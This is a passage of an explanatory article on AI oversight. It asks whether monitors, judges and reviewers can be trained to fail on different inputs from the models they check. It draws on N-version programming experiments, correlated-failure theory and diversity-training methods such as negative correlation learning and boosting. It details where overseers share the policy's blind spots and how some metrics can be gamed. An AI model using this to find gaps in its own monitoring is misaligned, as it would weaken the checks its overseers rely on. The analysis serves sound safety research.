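# Can AI overseers be trained to fail differently from the models they check?

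## What it means for an overseer to fail differently

AI developers increasingly use one AI model to check the work of another, because AI models already produce more code and text than people can read closely. The checking model, called an *overseer*, might read a program for bugs, grade an answer, or watch an AI agent's actions for signs of harm. The model it checks is called the *policy*. Overseers also have narrower names for specific jobs. A *monitor* flags harmful or improper actions, a *judge* scores or compares answers, and a *verifier* decides whether an answer is correct.

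An overseer adds safety only when the policy makes a mistake and the overseer notices. Language models learn from similar text with similar methods, so the overseer may make mistakes in the same cases as the policy. Before asking whether developers can train an overseer to make mistakes in different cases, we need to define "different", and the most natural definition is a poor training target.

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the code reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. The reviewer reads proposed code changes, can open the whole codebase and run programs, and comments on what looks wrong. By October 2025 it handled more than 100,000 changes a day from outside OpenAI. Codex's code writer and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. Suppose the writer relies on a wrong assumption about how a library treats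 an empty list, and produces a function that crashes on one. A reviewer that relies on the same assumption will approve the function. This is a *joint failure*, in which the policy (here, the writer) makes an error and the overseer (the reviewer) misses it.

Trębacz and colleagues watch for this by comparing the reviewer's comments on code from Codex with its comments on code from people. Authors changed their code after 46% of the comments on Codex's code and 53% of the comments on human code. The team takes this as a sign that the reviewer still works on its own model's output. But both figures cover only comments the reviewer made, so they leave out errors that Codex made and the reviewer missed.

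### Two models that answer the same questions

The simplest way to put a number on shared failure is to give two models the same questions and mark each answer right or wrong. Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, sort the results into a two-by-two table. Let *a* be the number of questions both models get right, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one of them gets right, and *d* the number both get wrong. The *error correlation* is then

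r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)],

which is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two lists of ones and zeros. It is zero when the errors fall independently, positive when they coincide more often than chance would have it, and negative when they coincide less often.

If the models have error rates p and q, the share of questions on which both are wrong is pq + r√[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)]. Take two models that are each wrong 10% of the time. The expression shrinks to 0.01 + 0.09r, and 1,000 questions divide up like this:

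| Error correlation | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 900 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 90 | 855 |
| 0 | 10 | 180 | 810 |
| −0.11 | 0 | 200 | 800 |

In the top row, the second model adds nothing. *The Specification as Quality Gate (2026)* warns that a code writer and a code reviewer from the same model family can come close to this, because their joint miss rate approaches the miss rate of either model alone. If their errors were independent, the joint rate would be the product of the two individual rates. Going from perfect correlation to none removes 90 of the 100 shared errors, so negative correlation can remove at most the other ten.

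The bottom row is the lower limit, since two models cannot share fewer than zero errors. For two models with the same error rate p, up to one half, the lowest possible correlation is −p/(1 − p). *Bernoulli Correlations and Cut Polytopes* (Huber and Marić, 2017) treats the general problem of which correlations yes-or-no variables can have. At an error rate of 40%, the limit is −0.67. Independent models would still share errors on 16% of questions, and negative correlation could reduce that to zero. At an error rate of 1%, the limit is −0.01, and independent models would share an error only once in 10,000 questions. Negative correlation therefore improves less on independence as the models become more accurate.

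The two-by-two table leaves out whether two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure that counts different wrong answers as a disagreement, where simpler measures count them as a shared failure. The distinction matters for oversight because a verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers would reject the policy's wrong answer if its own wrong answer were different.

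### An overseer that only accepts or rejects

Many overseers accept or reject the policy's output without answering the question themselves. Their verdicts can be wrong in two ways. The *miss rate* m is the share of the policy's errors that the overseer accepts. The *false-alarm rate* f is the share of the policy's correct outputs that it rejects.

Let the policy err with probability p. The overseer's verdict is wrong with probability m when the policy errs and with probability f when it does not, so its overall error rate is pm + (1 − p)f. Both err together with probability pm. The covariance of the two errors (the numerator of the correlation) is the joint probability minus the product of the separate ones:

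pm − p[pm + (1 − p)f] = p(1 − p)(m − f).

The measure depends on the overseer only through the difference m − f, which makes it easy to game. An overseer that rejects every output misses no errors (m = 0) but rejects all correct work (f = 1). Its verdict is wrong exactly when the policy is right, so its error correlation with the policy is −1, yet it is useless. An overseer that flips a coin scores zero, the same as one that misses 2% of errors and rejects 2% of correct work.

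Real reviewers can come close to the degenerate case. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested twelve language models on 114 pairs of hardware modules written in the chip-design language Verilog. One module in each pair was correct and the other was buggy, and the models judged each module separately. GPT-4.1 accepted only 1.8% of the buggy modules but rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, with extended thinking, accepted 2.6% and rejected 1.8%. If a bug counts as the policy's error, the identity gives an error correlation of about −0.62 for GPT-4.1 and about +0.03 for Haiku. By this measure, GPT-4.1's failures differ much more from the policy's than Haiku's do. But GPT-4.1 classified only 70% of modules correctly, against Haiku's 97%, and an audit found that eight or nine of its correct rejections rested on false technical claims.

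Looking only at the accepted modules also misses GPT-4.1's problem, which was rejecting correct ones. About 96% of the modules it accepted were correct, against 97% for Haiku.

A sensible target is therefore a low miss rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, report both kinds of error for Claude models that reviewed 90 patches (proposed code changes) written by AI agents for the web framework Django. Every patch had passed the benchmark's own tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. On low effort, Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 37 of the wrong patches and rejected 2 of the 35 correct ones. On high effort, it accepted 25 of the wrong patches and again rejected 2 correct ones.

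In the larger pool of Django patches that pass the ordinary tests, about 16.7% are wrong. With p at that value, the extra effort reduces joint failures from 11.2% of all patches to 7.6%, and the error correlation from about 0.63 to about 0.45. The correlation fell because the reviewer missed fewer wrong patches at the same false-alarm rate, although nobody had tried to make the reviewer different.

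The miss rates may be overstated. For 32 of the 55 wrong patches, a model that Shen and colleagues used as a coder judged that the original bug report did not require what the failing test checks. Across all models and settings, 290 reviews accepted a wrong patch, and 111 of them had named the defect, so a miss does not always mean that the reviewer failed to notice the defect.

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on the use. Trębacz and colleagues kept the rate low in their deployed reviewer, even though it found fewer bugs as a result, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They accept a higher rate in a *reward model*, a judge whose score is used to train the policy, because no engineer has to read its output.

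A high miss rate may reflect a verifier's general leniency rather than errors it shares with the policy. *Verification Mirage (2026)*, a study of medical image questions, therefore tests whether a verifier accepts its own wrong answers more readily than other models' wrong answers, adjusting for how lenient each verifier is in general and how persuasive each model's errors are. The test also has to use the policy's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent on random errors and poor on those of the model it checks, as *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses (2026)* points out. In Mahmud's results on the same 42 designs, the twelve models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, most of them from code-writing models, and 9 of 504 artificial ones made by changing a single operator.

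### What a panel of judges is worth

Developers also combine several judges, by averaging their scores or letting them vote. Such a group is an *ensemble*, and here correlation among the judges decides how much the extra members add. For J judges whose errors have equal variance and average correlation r, the averaged score is as precise as that of

J / [1 + (J − 1)r]

independent judges. This is the number of *effective votes*. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers choose the better of two answers on the benchmark RewardBench and measured an average correlation of 0.44. Nine divided by 4.52 is 1.99. At that correlation no panel of any size can exceed 1/0.44, or about 2.3 votes, and the best single judge was in fact right more often than the panel, 95.5% of the time against 92.7%.

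Negative correlation is also limited here. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives the lowest possible average correlation among J judges as r = −1/(J − 1). At that value, the denominator reaches zero and the judges' errors cancel exactly. The minimum is −1 for two judges, −0.125 for nine and about −0.01 for a hundred, because a judge that errs in the opposite direction from one judge must err in the same direction as others. The errors of a large panel can therefore be nearly independent but not strongly negatively correlated.

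Averaging never removes a *common-mode error*, one that all the judges make together, such as a shared preference for long answers. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect such an error from the judges' scores alone, because good answers with a shared bias against them can get the same scores as mediocre answers with no bias. Detecting it requires an outside measure of quality.

### Differing from each other and differing from the policy

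Discussions of "diverse" overseers often conflate two aims, although achieving one does not ensure the other. The first is for overseers to differ from each other, which is what effective votes measure. The second is for an overseer to differ from the policy, so that it catches what the policy gets wrong.

A panel's number of effective votes can be a poor guide to whether it catches the policy's errors. Nine copies of one judge count as one effective vote, but they are a good safeguard if that judge catches everything the policy gets wrong. Suppose instead that nine judges are each wrong on 10% of cases. They all accept one kind of bug, which makes up 1% of cases, and their other errors are independent. The correlation between any two judges' errors is only about 0.09, so the formula gives about five effective votes. The panel will still pass that bug every time, even if it is the policy's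 most common mistake.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found a benefit from using reviewers that differed from each other, but no clear benefit from using a single reviewer that differed from the writer. The reviewers checked 30 programs, tutorials and scripts written by one model, apparently Claude Opus 4.6, with five planted errors in each. A single review by GPT-5.4, a different developer's model, did not score significantly better than a review by the writing model in a fresh session. But two reviews, one from each model, found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two sessions of the writing model.

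The result is suggestive at most. The errors were planted rather than made by the writer. The mixed pair also did not significantly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the stronger reviewer.

An overseer's difference from the policy it checks matters most for safety, and researchers hold three views on how to achieve it. Some think developers can train it in, much as older work on classifiers, cited by Kuncheva and Whitaker, sought negative correlation by altering the training data or the model's parameters. Others would rather make overseers stronger. They can point to *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which revision by a different but weaker model cut the share of programs that passed their tests from 91.4% to 82.8%. Still others think the difference must come from separate origins or separate evidence. *When Does Verification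 Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) fits this view, since it found that verifiers help most when the answers come from another family of models.

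## The theory behind forcing systems to fail on different inputs

Engineers tried to make redundant programs differ from one another long before language models existed. They protected hardware with spare parts that could take over when others wore out, but a spare copy of a program has the same bugs as the original. In *N-version programming*, a method from the 1970s, N separate teams each write their own version of a program from the same specification. All the versions run on every input, and the system compares their outputs or takes a majority vote.

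The Airbus A310 used two versions of the program that controls its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set amount. Swedish State Railways used a signalling system around Gothenburg that turned the signals red if its two versions disagreed. An error in such a system goes unnoticed only if both versions fail on the same input. If each version fails on one input in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million.

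### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote their own version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program read radar data, checked fifteen mostly geometric conditions and determined whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on one million new random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program.

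Each version was very reliable on its own. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the versions had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, ten times as many and about 100 standard deviations above the expected number. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The students had not copied from each other, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson first examined all involved versions from both universities. The faults came from gaps in understanding that several students happened to share. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. When checking whether three points lie on a line, more than one student remembered only one of the two angles (0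 and 180 degrees) at which they do.

Versions built on the same misconception did not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake made each of the four versions fail on between 71 and 206 inputs, but it made two or more of them fail together on only eight.

The experiment covered one short program written by students. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, point out that across all possible trios of versions in the same data, a majority vote was on average about ten times as reliable as a single version. But some trios were considerably less reliable than some single versions.

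### Why separate work does not give independent failures

A year before the experiment appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had published an explanation for results of this kind. Let d(x) be the chance that a version fails on input x, if we pick the version at random from all those that programmers might write. This is the *difficulty* of the input. Now pick two versions separately. On any particular input their failures are independent, so both fail with probability d(x)². But a system has to handle many inputs, so we need the average over all of them:

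P(one version fails) = E[d]

P(both fail) = E[d²] = (E[d])² + Var(d)

The term (E[d])² is the probability that two versions would both fail if their failures were independent. The actual probability is higher by the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. Eckhardt and Lee prove that the versions fail independently only if every input that can occur is equally difficult.

Suppose each version fails with probability 0.02 on half the inputs and 0.18 on the other half. Each version fails on 10% of inputs overall, so independent versions would fail together on 1%. These versions fail together on 1.64%, the average of 0.02² and 0.18². When one version fails, the input is probably one of the hard ones, so the chance that the other version fails too rises from 10% to 16.4%. The error correlation, as defined in the previous section, is only 0.07, yet joint failures are 64% more common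 than under independence.

The penalty becomes much larger when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. In a small example from Littlewood and colleagues, only 1% of inputs can cause failures, and a typical version fails on 0.58% of inputs. Two versions fail together on 0.37%, about 110 times as often as independent versions would. Keeping the teams apart does not prevent these shared failures, because they come from the inputs and not from communication between the teams.

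### Two methods with opposite weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that both versions come from the same pool, so whatever is hard for one is hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, drop this assumption. They let the two teams use different development methods, A and B, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. Each method has its own difficulty for each input, and the chance that both versions fail becomes

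P(both fail) = E[d_A d_B] = E[d_A] E[d_B] + Cov(d_A, d_B).

The covariance takes the place of the variance, and a covariance can be negative. If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, and the other way round, the two versions fail together less often than independent versions would. With the same numbers as before, each version still fails on 10% of inputs, but the joint failures depend on how the difficulties line up:

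| Difficulty for the second version | Both fail, first half of inputs | Both fail, second half | Both fail overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for the first (0.02, then 0.18) | 0.0004 | 0.0324 | 0.0164 |
| Constant (0.10 throughout) | 0.0020 | 0.0180 | 0.0100 |
| Opposite (0.18, then 0.02) | 0.0036 | 0.0036 | 0.0036 |

Using two development methods can reduce joint failures even if the inputs that are hard for one method are not easy for the other. Let d_A and d_B be the probabilities that versions built by methods A and B fail on a given input. Since (d_A − d_B)² is never negative, E[d_A d_B] is at most the average of E[d_A²] and E[d_B²]. A mixed pair therefore fails together no more often than the average of the rates for two A versions and two B versions. If those two rates are equal, mixing the methods cannot increase joint failures and may reduce them. This is the theoretical basis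 for the view that developers can deliberately make systems fail on different inputs.

If B is worse than A, mixing the two methods can make joint failures more common. Suppose B fails on 60% of the inputs that are easy for A and on 15% of those that are hard for A. The covariance is negative, so the two methods have opposite weaknesses. But the mixed pair fails together on 1.95% of inputs, compared with 1.64% for two A versions. Littlewood and colleagues warn project managers about this risk, because they rarely know the methods' strengths well enough to do this calculation.

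They also doubt that anyone could justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive covariance for Knight and Leveson's data. The covariance was negative for another experiment, in which researchers had planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. The calculation also needed 13 programs by one method and 29 by the other, more than any ordinary software project writes. AI developers are better placed to calculate covariance, since they can run a model on the same task many times and count its failures.

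A neural network's closest equivalent to a development method is its combination of architecture, training data and training objective. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) observe in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* that these determine the network's design choices, which no engineer makes explicitly. A developer who wants an overseer with different weaknesses therefore has to change one of the three and then check where the new model fails.

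### What disagreement does for an average

Machine-learning researchers have a separate theory of diversity, which deals with ensembles. Its central result is the *ambiguity decomposition*, which Krogh and Vedelsby published in the 1990s. Several models predict a number y, and the ensemble's prediction q̄ is the average of the members' predictions qᵢ. Then

(q̄ − y)² = average of (qᵢ − y)² − average of (qᵢ − q̄)².

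When an ensemble averages its members' predictions, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the spread of their predictions. Each member's error is the difference between its prediction and the average prediction, plus the difference between the average and the target: qᵢ − y = (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y). Squaring both sides and averaging over the members shows that their average squared error equals the spread plus the ensemble's squared error. The cross-term vanishes because the members' differences from the average add up to zero.

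Suppose the target is 10 and the predictions are 8 and 14. Their average is 11, so the ensemble's squared error is 1. The members' squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10, and each prediction is 3 away from 11, which makes the spread 9. The table adds two other pairs of predictions:

| Predictions for a target of 10 | Average member error | Spread | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 14 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
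| 12 and 14 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 6 and 16 | 26 | 25 | 1 |

The pair 12 and 14 has the same average member error as 8 and 14, but both predictions are too high, so averaging them helps little. The pair 6 and 16 has a far larger spread than 8 and 14, but the ensemble is no more accurate, because the average member error rises by as much as the spread. *Negative correlation learning*, a training method that rewards spread, therefore has to balance spread against member error.

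Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, extend the result to the loss that we should expect when the training data vary:

expected loss = average bias + average variance − diversity,

leaving aside noise in the data. *Bias* is the error that remains after averaging over all the training sets a model might have had. *Variance* is how much the model's prediction changes from one training set to another, and *diversity* is how much the members disagree. The equation is exact for squared error and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers and language models, provided that the ensemble combines its members in the way that matches the loss. For cross-entropy, it has to take a geometric rather than an ordinary average of the predicted probabilities.

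Wood and colleagues conclude that developers should not try to maximise diversity, because a change that increases it may also increase bias or variance. Rosales and colleagues found a pattern that fits this advice when they averaged the outputs within each of the 364 possible trios of 14 image classifiers. The more a trio's members disagreed in their predictions, the less the trio tended to improve on its best member.

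In both equations, diversity depends only on the predictions, so it can be measured without knowing the right answer. This no longer works when an answer is simply right or wrong. Suppose three judges vote on whether answer A or answer B is better, and the votes are A, A and B. If A is better, taking the majority vote lowers the error rate from one third, the judges' average, to zero, but if B is better, it raises the error rate from two-thirds to one, even though the judges disagree equally in both cases. Wood and colleagues can still calculate the effect of diversity for this kind of loss, but only by using the correct labels.

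Diversity can therefore make a majority vote worse, as Littlewood and colleagues also note. Suppose 3% of inputs are troublesome and fall into three equal groups, and each of three versions fails on a different pair of groups. Each version fails on 2% of inputs, so a vote among three copies of one version would also be wrong on 2%. But when the three different versions vote, two of them fail on every troublesome input, so the majority is wrong on 3%.

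A system that ran the same three versions and stopped whenever they disagreed would catch every one of these failures, because the three versions never all fail at once.

### The result that fits an overseer

An overseer is more like the system that stops at a disagreement than the one that votes. It either stops the policy's error or lets it through, and its verdict isn't averaged with the policy's answer, so what matters is the rate of joint failures. Littlewood and Miller's formula applies to this arrangement, while the ambiguity decomposition and the results of Wood and colleagues apply to a panel of judges, whose members are peers.

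Their formula originally described two programs that do the same job. But Littlewood and colleagues also consider code that only monitors a main program, and ask how likely it is to fail when the main program does. Popov and Strigini write in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software* that the most popular protections against design faults are asymmetric, with a primary part that performs the computation and a secondary part that has a different role.

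To adapt the formula, let d(x) be the chance that the policy makes an error on task x, and m(x) the chance that the overseer accepts an error on that task. Joint failures then occur at the rate E[d·m]. Dividing by the policy's error rate gives the overseer's miss rate:

miss rate = E[m] + Cov(d, m) / E[d].

E[m] is how often the overseer would accept errors if they were spread evenly over all tasks. The other term is positive if the overseer is weakest on the tasks where the policy is weakest. Suppose the policy errs on 2% of the tasks in an easy half and 18% of those in a hard half, and the overseer's m(x) averages 10%. If m(x) is also 2% on the easy half and 18% on the hard half, the overseer's miss rate is 16.4%. If those two values are swapped, its miss rate is 3.6%.

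An overseer that accepts 3.6% of errors on every task would do just as well, without differing from the policy in any interesting way. The formula therefore gives difference no advantage over strength, but it does show where extra strength helps most. In this example, nine-tenths of the policy's errors fall in the hard half, so reducing the share of errors the overseer accepts there by one percentage point prevents nine times as many joint failures as the same reduction in the easy half.

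Unlike the programs, an overseer reads the policy's answer before deciding, so a persuasive wrong answer may be harder to catch than a clumsy one on the same task. The formula can account for this if x stands for the task and the answer together. The formula also leaves out false alarms, so, as with the error correlation, comparisons are useful only at a fixed false-alarm rate.

### The experiment repeated with AI-written code

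AI has made it easy to produce dozens of versions of a program, and two groups have used it to test again whether versions fail independently. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used 23 language models in five coding agents (software that lets a model edit files and run programs) and asked for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed a 200-test screen like the one used in 1986, and they ran those 48 on one million random inputs.

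Of the 48 versions, 27 never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with an expected 115 if their failures had been independent. That is 3.7 times as many, a smaller excess than in 1986. The ratio is misleading, though, because one bad version failed on 10,469 inputs and so would often have failed on the same inputs as others by chance. It accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Among the 17 Rust versions, about 5 coincidences were expected and 419 were observed.

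The number was also 419 among the Pascal versions and among the Python versions, which suggests that one shared bug caused nearly all the joint failures. Ron and colleagues traced most faults to two of the fifteen conditions, which ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct approach is to find the smallest circle that contains the points. Many versions instead calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger if the points lie almost on a line.

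Changing the agent helped for some pairs of versions but not most. Ron and colleagues calculated the error correlation for every pair in which both versions failed at least once. Of the 158 pairs from different agents, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs, so either version would be almost useless as a check on the other. Another 50 had a correlation of zero or below. Of the 52 pairs from the same agent, 34 failed on the same inputs and only 6 had a correlation of zero or below.

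Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for single versions to 131 for majority votes of three. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. However, much of the improvement came from outvoting the one bad version, which contributes 218 of the 387 failures in the average. Voting would also have helped far more if the versions had failed independently. The 115 or so coincidences expected under independence, divided among 1,128 pairs, make roughly 0.1 per pair. A trio contains three pairs, so it would have failed on about 0.3 inputs in a million instead of 131.

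That experiment used a single specification and one attempt for each combination of agent, model and language. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader study in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, although they left out the largest models. They had twelve language models attempt 224 programming-contest problems in five programming languages, using three styles of prompt. After discarding programs that failed basic tests, they compared which of the remaining tests each program failed.

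About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict, and 72% did so on edge cases such as inputs of the maximum size. Nogueira and colleagues' average score on ordinary tests corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.7. The correlation ranges from about 0.3 to 0.8 across pairs of models, and the stronger models' errors were less correlated with those of the others.

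The gains from voting were small. Single programs passed every test 88% of the time, majority votes of three 90% and majority votes of five 91%. To separate the effect of diversity from the quality of the programs, Nogueira and colleagues also calculated how much of the gain available under independence each kind of trio achieved:

| What the trio has in common or varies | Share of the possible gain if the same | Share if mixed |
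|---|---|---|
| Model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of prompt | 41% | 44% |

Mixing models made the most difference, but even the most accurate pair of models (97%) did not beat the best single model (98%). Asking a model to be different is the easiest way to force diversity. One of the three prompt styles explicitly asked for unconventional solutions, but the style of prompt had almost no effect on which tests the programs failed.

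Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 of the partly correct programs and found that different patterns of failure often had the same cause. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the size of a grid when the answer depended on how its contents were arranged. As with the cosine mistake in 1986, a shared misconception can make different programs fail on different inputs. One program can then catch some of another's failures, but the shared weakness may reappear on new inputs.

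Neither experiment tested Littlewood and Miller's more optimistic case, because nobody chose or trained the models to have opposite weaknesses. Ron and colleagues acknowledge that, in Littlewood and Miller's terms, changing the agent, model and language did not amount to using fundamentally different methods. Knight and Leveson had already suggested a more deliberate approach in 1986. They wrote that hardware designers work out which failures their designs have in common and change the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to avoid shared faults.

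## Training objectives that reward difference

Developers can reward difference during training instead of hoping that separate development will produce different failures. Most methods add a *diversity objective*, a term in the training loss that rewards a model for differing from others. These methods are the technical basis for the view that developers can train an overseer to fail differently. But researchers designed them for ensembles, so we need to ask whether the difference each one rewards would help an overseer catch a policy's errors.

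| Method | What the training needs | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Negative correlation learning | Labels and the other models' outputs | Errors that cancel in an average |
| Boosting | Labels and a record of which cases earlier models got wrong | Being right where earlier models were wrong |
| Disagreement on unlabelled data | Labels, the other model's outputs and a sample of unlabelled data | Different predictions where the labels leave a choice |
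| Representation penalties | Labels and the other model's internal activations | Different internal features |

### Negative correlation learning

In *Ensemble learning via negative correlation* (1999), Liu and Yao train all the networks in an ensemble at the same time, so that each can adjust to the others. They aim for negatively correlated errors rather than merely uncorrelated ones, to encourage the networks to specialise. As in the previous section, let qᵢ be the prediction of network i, q̄ the ensemble's average and y the target. The loss for network i is

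½(qᵢ − y)² + λ(qᵢ − q̄) × [sum of (qⱼ − q̄) over the other networks].

The first term is the ordinary squared error. In the second, the sum over the other networks equals −(qᵢ − q̄), because all the differences from the average add up to zero. The penalty is therefore −λ(qᵢ − q̄)², and it lowers the loss as the network moves away from the average. The parameter λ sets its strength. Training changes each prediction in proportion to

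(qᵢ − y) − λ(qᵢ − q̄) = (1 − λ)(qᵢ − y) + λ(q̄ − y).

The parameter λ sets which error each network in the ensemble learns to correct, from only its own at λ = 0 to only the ensemble's at λ = 1. Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005) showed in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles* that this rule minimises the members' average squared error minus λ times their spread. By the ambiguity decomposition, that quantity equals the ensemble's squared error when λ = 1.

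In the earlier example, two networks predict 8 and 14 for a target of 10. Suppose one training step changes the predictions directly, with a step size of 0.1 and λ = 0.5. The expression for the first network is (8 − 10) − 0.5(8 − 11) = −0.5, so its prediction rises by 0.05. For the second it is (14 − 10) − 0.5(14 − 11) = 2.5, so its prediction falls by 0.25.

| λ | First network (was 8) | Second network (was 14) | Average (was 11) | Spread (was 9) |
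|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.20 | 13.60 | 10.90 | 7.29 |
| 0.5 | 8.05 | 13.75 | 10.90 | 8.12 |
| 1 | 7.90 | 13.90 | 10.90 | 9.00 |

The average improves by the same amount whatever the value of λ. The penalty only changes how much of the correction each network makes. At λ = 1, the first network moves away from the target because the average is still too high. In a real network, a step changes weights that affect many inputs at once, so each network's share of the correction influences what it learns.

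The penalty cannot be arbitrarily strong. If network i raises its prediction by one unit, the expression above changes by 1 − λ(1 − 1/M), where M is the number of networks. Once this is negative, every step away from the average leads to a larger one. Brown and colleagues prove that λ must be less than M/(M − 1), which is 2 for two networks and about 1.09 for twelve. In their experiments, the error fell steadily as they strengthened the penalty, then rose sharply when the weights diverged.

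Their best result came from predicting a chemical property of 6,912 compounds with twelve networks of six hidden units each. Training the networks independently gave a mean squared error of 0.769, and adding the penalty reduced it to 0.587. A Gaussian process, a strong method that does not use neural networks, reached 0.601. But for predicting Boston house prices, two ordinary ensemble methods did better than negative correlation learning.

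The gains were largest for ensembles of many small networks and shrank as the individual networks grew. This is probably because a network with two hidden units cannot learn the whole task, so it helps if other networks learn part of it. Dividing the task is less necessary for larger networks, so the result may not apply to language models.

Later work applied the method to deep networks. *Robust Regression via Deep Negative Correlation Learning* (2019) reports that it produced much more varied ensemble members than conventional training did. Zhang, Hou and colleagues adapted it to classifiers in *Deep Negative Correlation Classification* (2022), and it worked even when the members shared most of their layers.

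*Self-Error Adjustment* (Zou, 2025) allows a wider range of trade-offs between accuracy and difference. For each network, Zou calculates the prediction that would make the ensemble exactly right if the others stayed the same. If the target is 10 and two networks predict 8 and 14, the first would need to predict 6. A parameter k then sets the value each network is trained to predict. For the first network, this is 10 at k = 0, 6 at k = 1, and 2 at k = 2, which is twice as far from the target as 6. Negative correlation learning with λ between 0 and 1 covers only the range up to k = 1.

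On nine small regression datasets, Zou's method had 5% to 17% less error than the best alternative, and on six classification datasets it was 1.5 to 2.3 percentage points more accurate. This suggests that rewarding difference need not make an ensemble less accurate, even at strengths beyond the usual range. However, Zou tried 21 values of k but only 11 of λ, so the wider search may explain part of the gain. The scores also measure the accuracy of whole ensembles, whereas an overseer has to be accurate on its own.

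The main problem with using this family of methods for oversight is that they can train an overseer to offset the policy's error instead of giving the correct answer. Suppose a fixed policy predicts 14 when the answer is 10, and a developer trains an overseer beside it with λ = 1. The overseer's loss is lowest when it predicts 6, because the two predictions then average 10. If it predicted 10, it would be correct and would still disagree with the policy, but its loss would be higher.

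### Boosting

Boosting trains models one after another, each trained with more emphasis on the cases that earlier models got wrong. AdaBoost, a classic version, multiplies the training weight of each case the previous model got wrong by (1 − ε)/ε relative to the cases it got right, where ε is that model's weighted error rate.

Suppose the first model gets 200 of 1,000 equally weighted cases wrong. Its error rate is 20%, so the weight of each wrong case is multiplied by 0.8/0.2 = 4. The 200 wrong cases now have a total weight of 800, the same as the 800 right ones, so the first model's error on the reweighted data is one half, no better than guessing. The same happens at any error rate ε, because the wrong cases' share of the original weight, ε, becomes ε × (1 − ε)/ε = 1 − ε, which equals the right cases' share. A copy of the first model would gain nothing, so the next model has to learn something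 else.

This objective has a simple meaning for oversight if we treat the first model as the policy. Let the second model be an overseer that answers the same yes-or-no questions and rejects any answer that differs from its own. Its miss rate m is the share of the policy's errors that it repeats, and its false-alarm rate f is the share of the policy's correct answers that it gets wrong. Each group of cases carries half the weight, so the overseer's weighted error is

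(m + f) / 2.

Unlike the error correlation, which depends on m − f, this measure is hard to game. An overseer scores one half whether it copies the policy, always gives the opposite answer, or flips a coin. But the measure weights the two rates equally. An overseer that catches every error but rejects half of all correct answers scores 0.25, the same as one that catches half the errors and never raises a false alarm. In the example, the first overseer would reject 400 correct answers and so be wrong on 40% of all questions, twice as often as the policy.

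Boosting needs reliable labels. If a case is mislabeled, good models will keep predicting a different answer from the label, and the case's relative weight will grow by a factor of four in every round with a 20% error rate. After three such rounds, it would count 64 times as much as a case that every model got right.

Some researchers have combined boosting with negative correlation. *Efficient Diversity-Driven Ensemble for Deep Neural Networks* (2021) considers the usual correlation penalties unsuitable for classification and describes AdaBoost.NC, which puts information about correlated errors into the case weights instead. In Zou's comparison, one such combined method came within half a percentage point of ordinary negative correlation learning on five of the six classification datasets and was 2.6 points worse on the sixth. A developer could also reweight training cases towards the errors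 of one policy, without building an ensemble.

### Disagreement where the labels leave a choice

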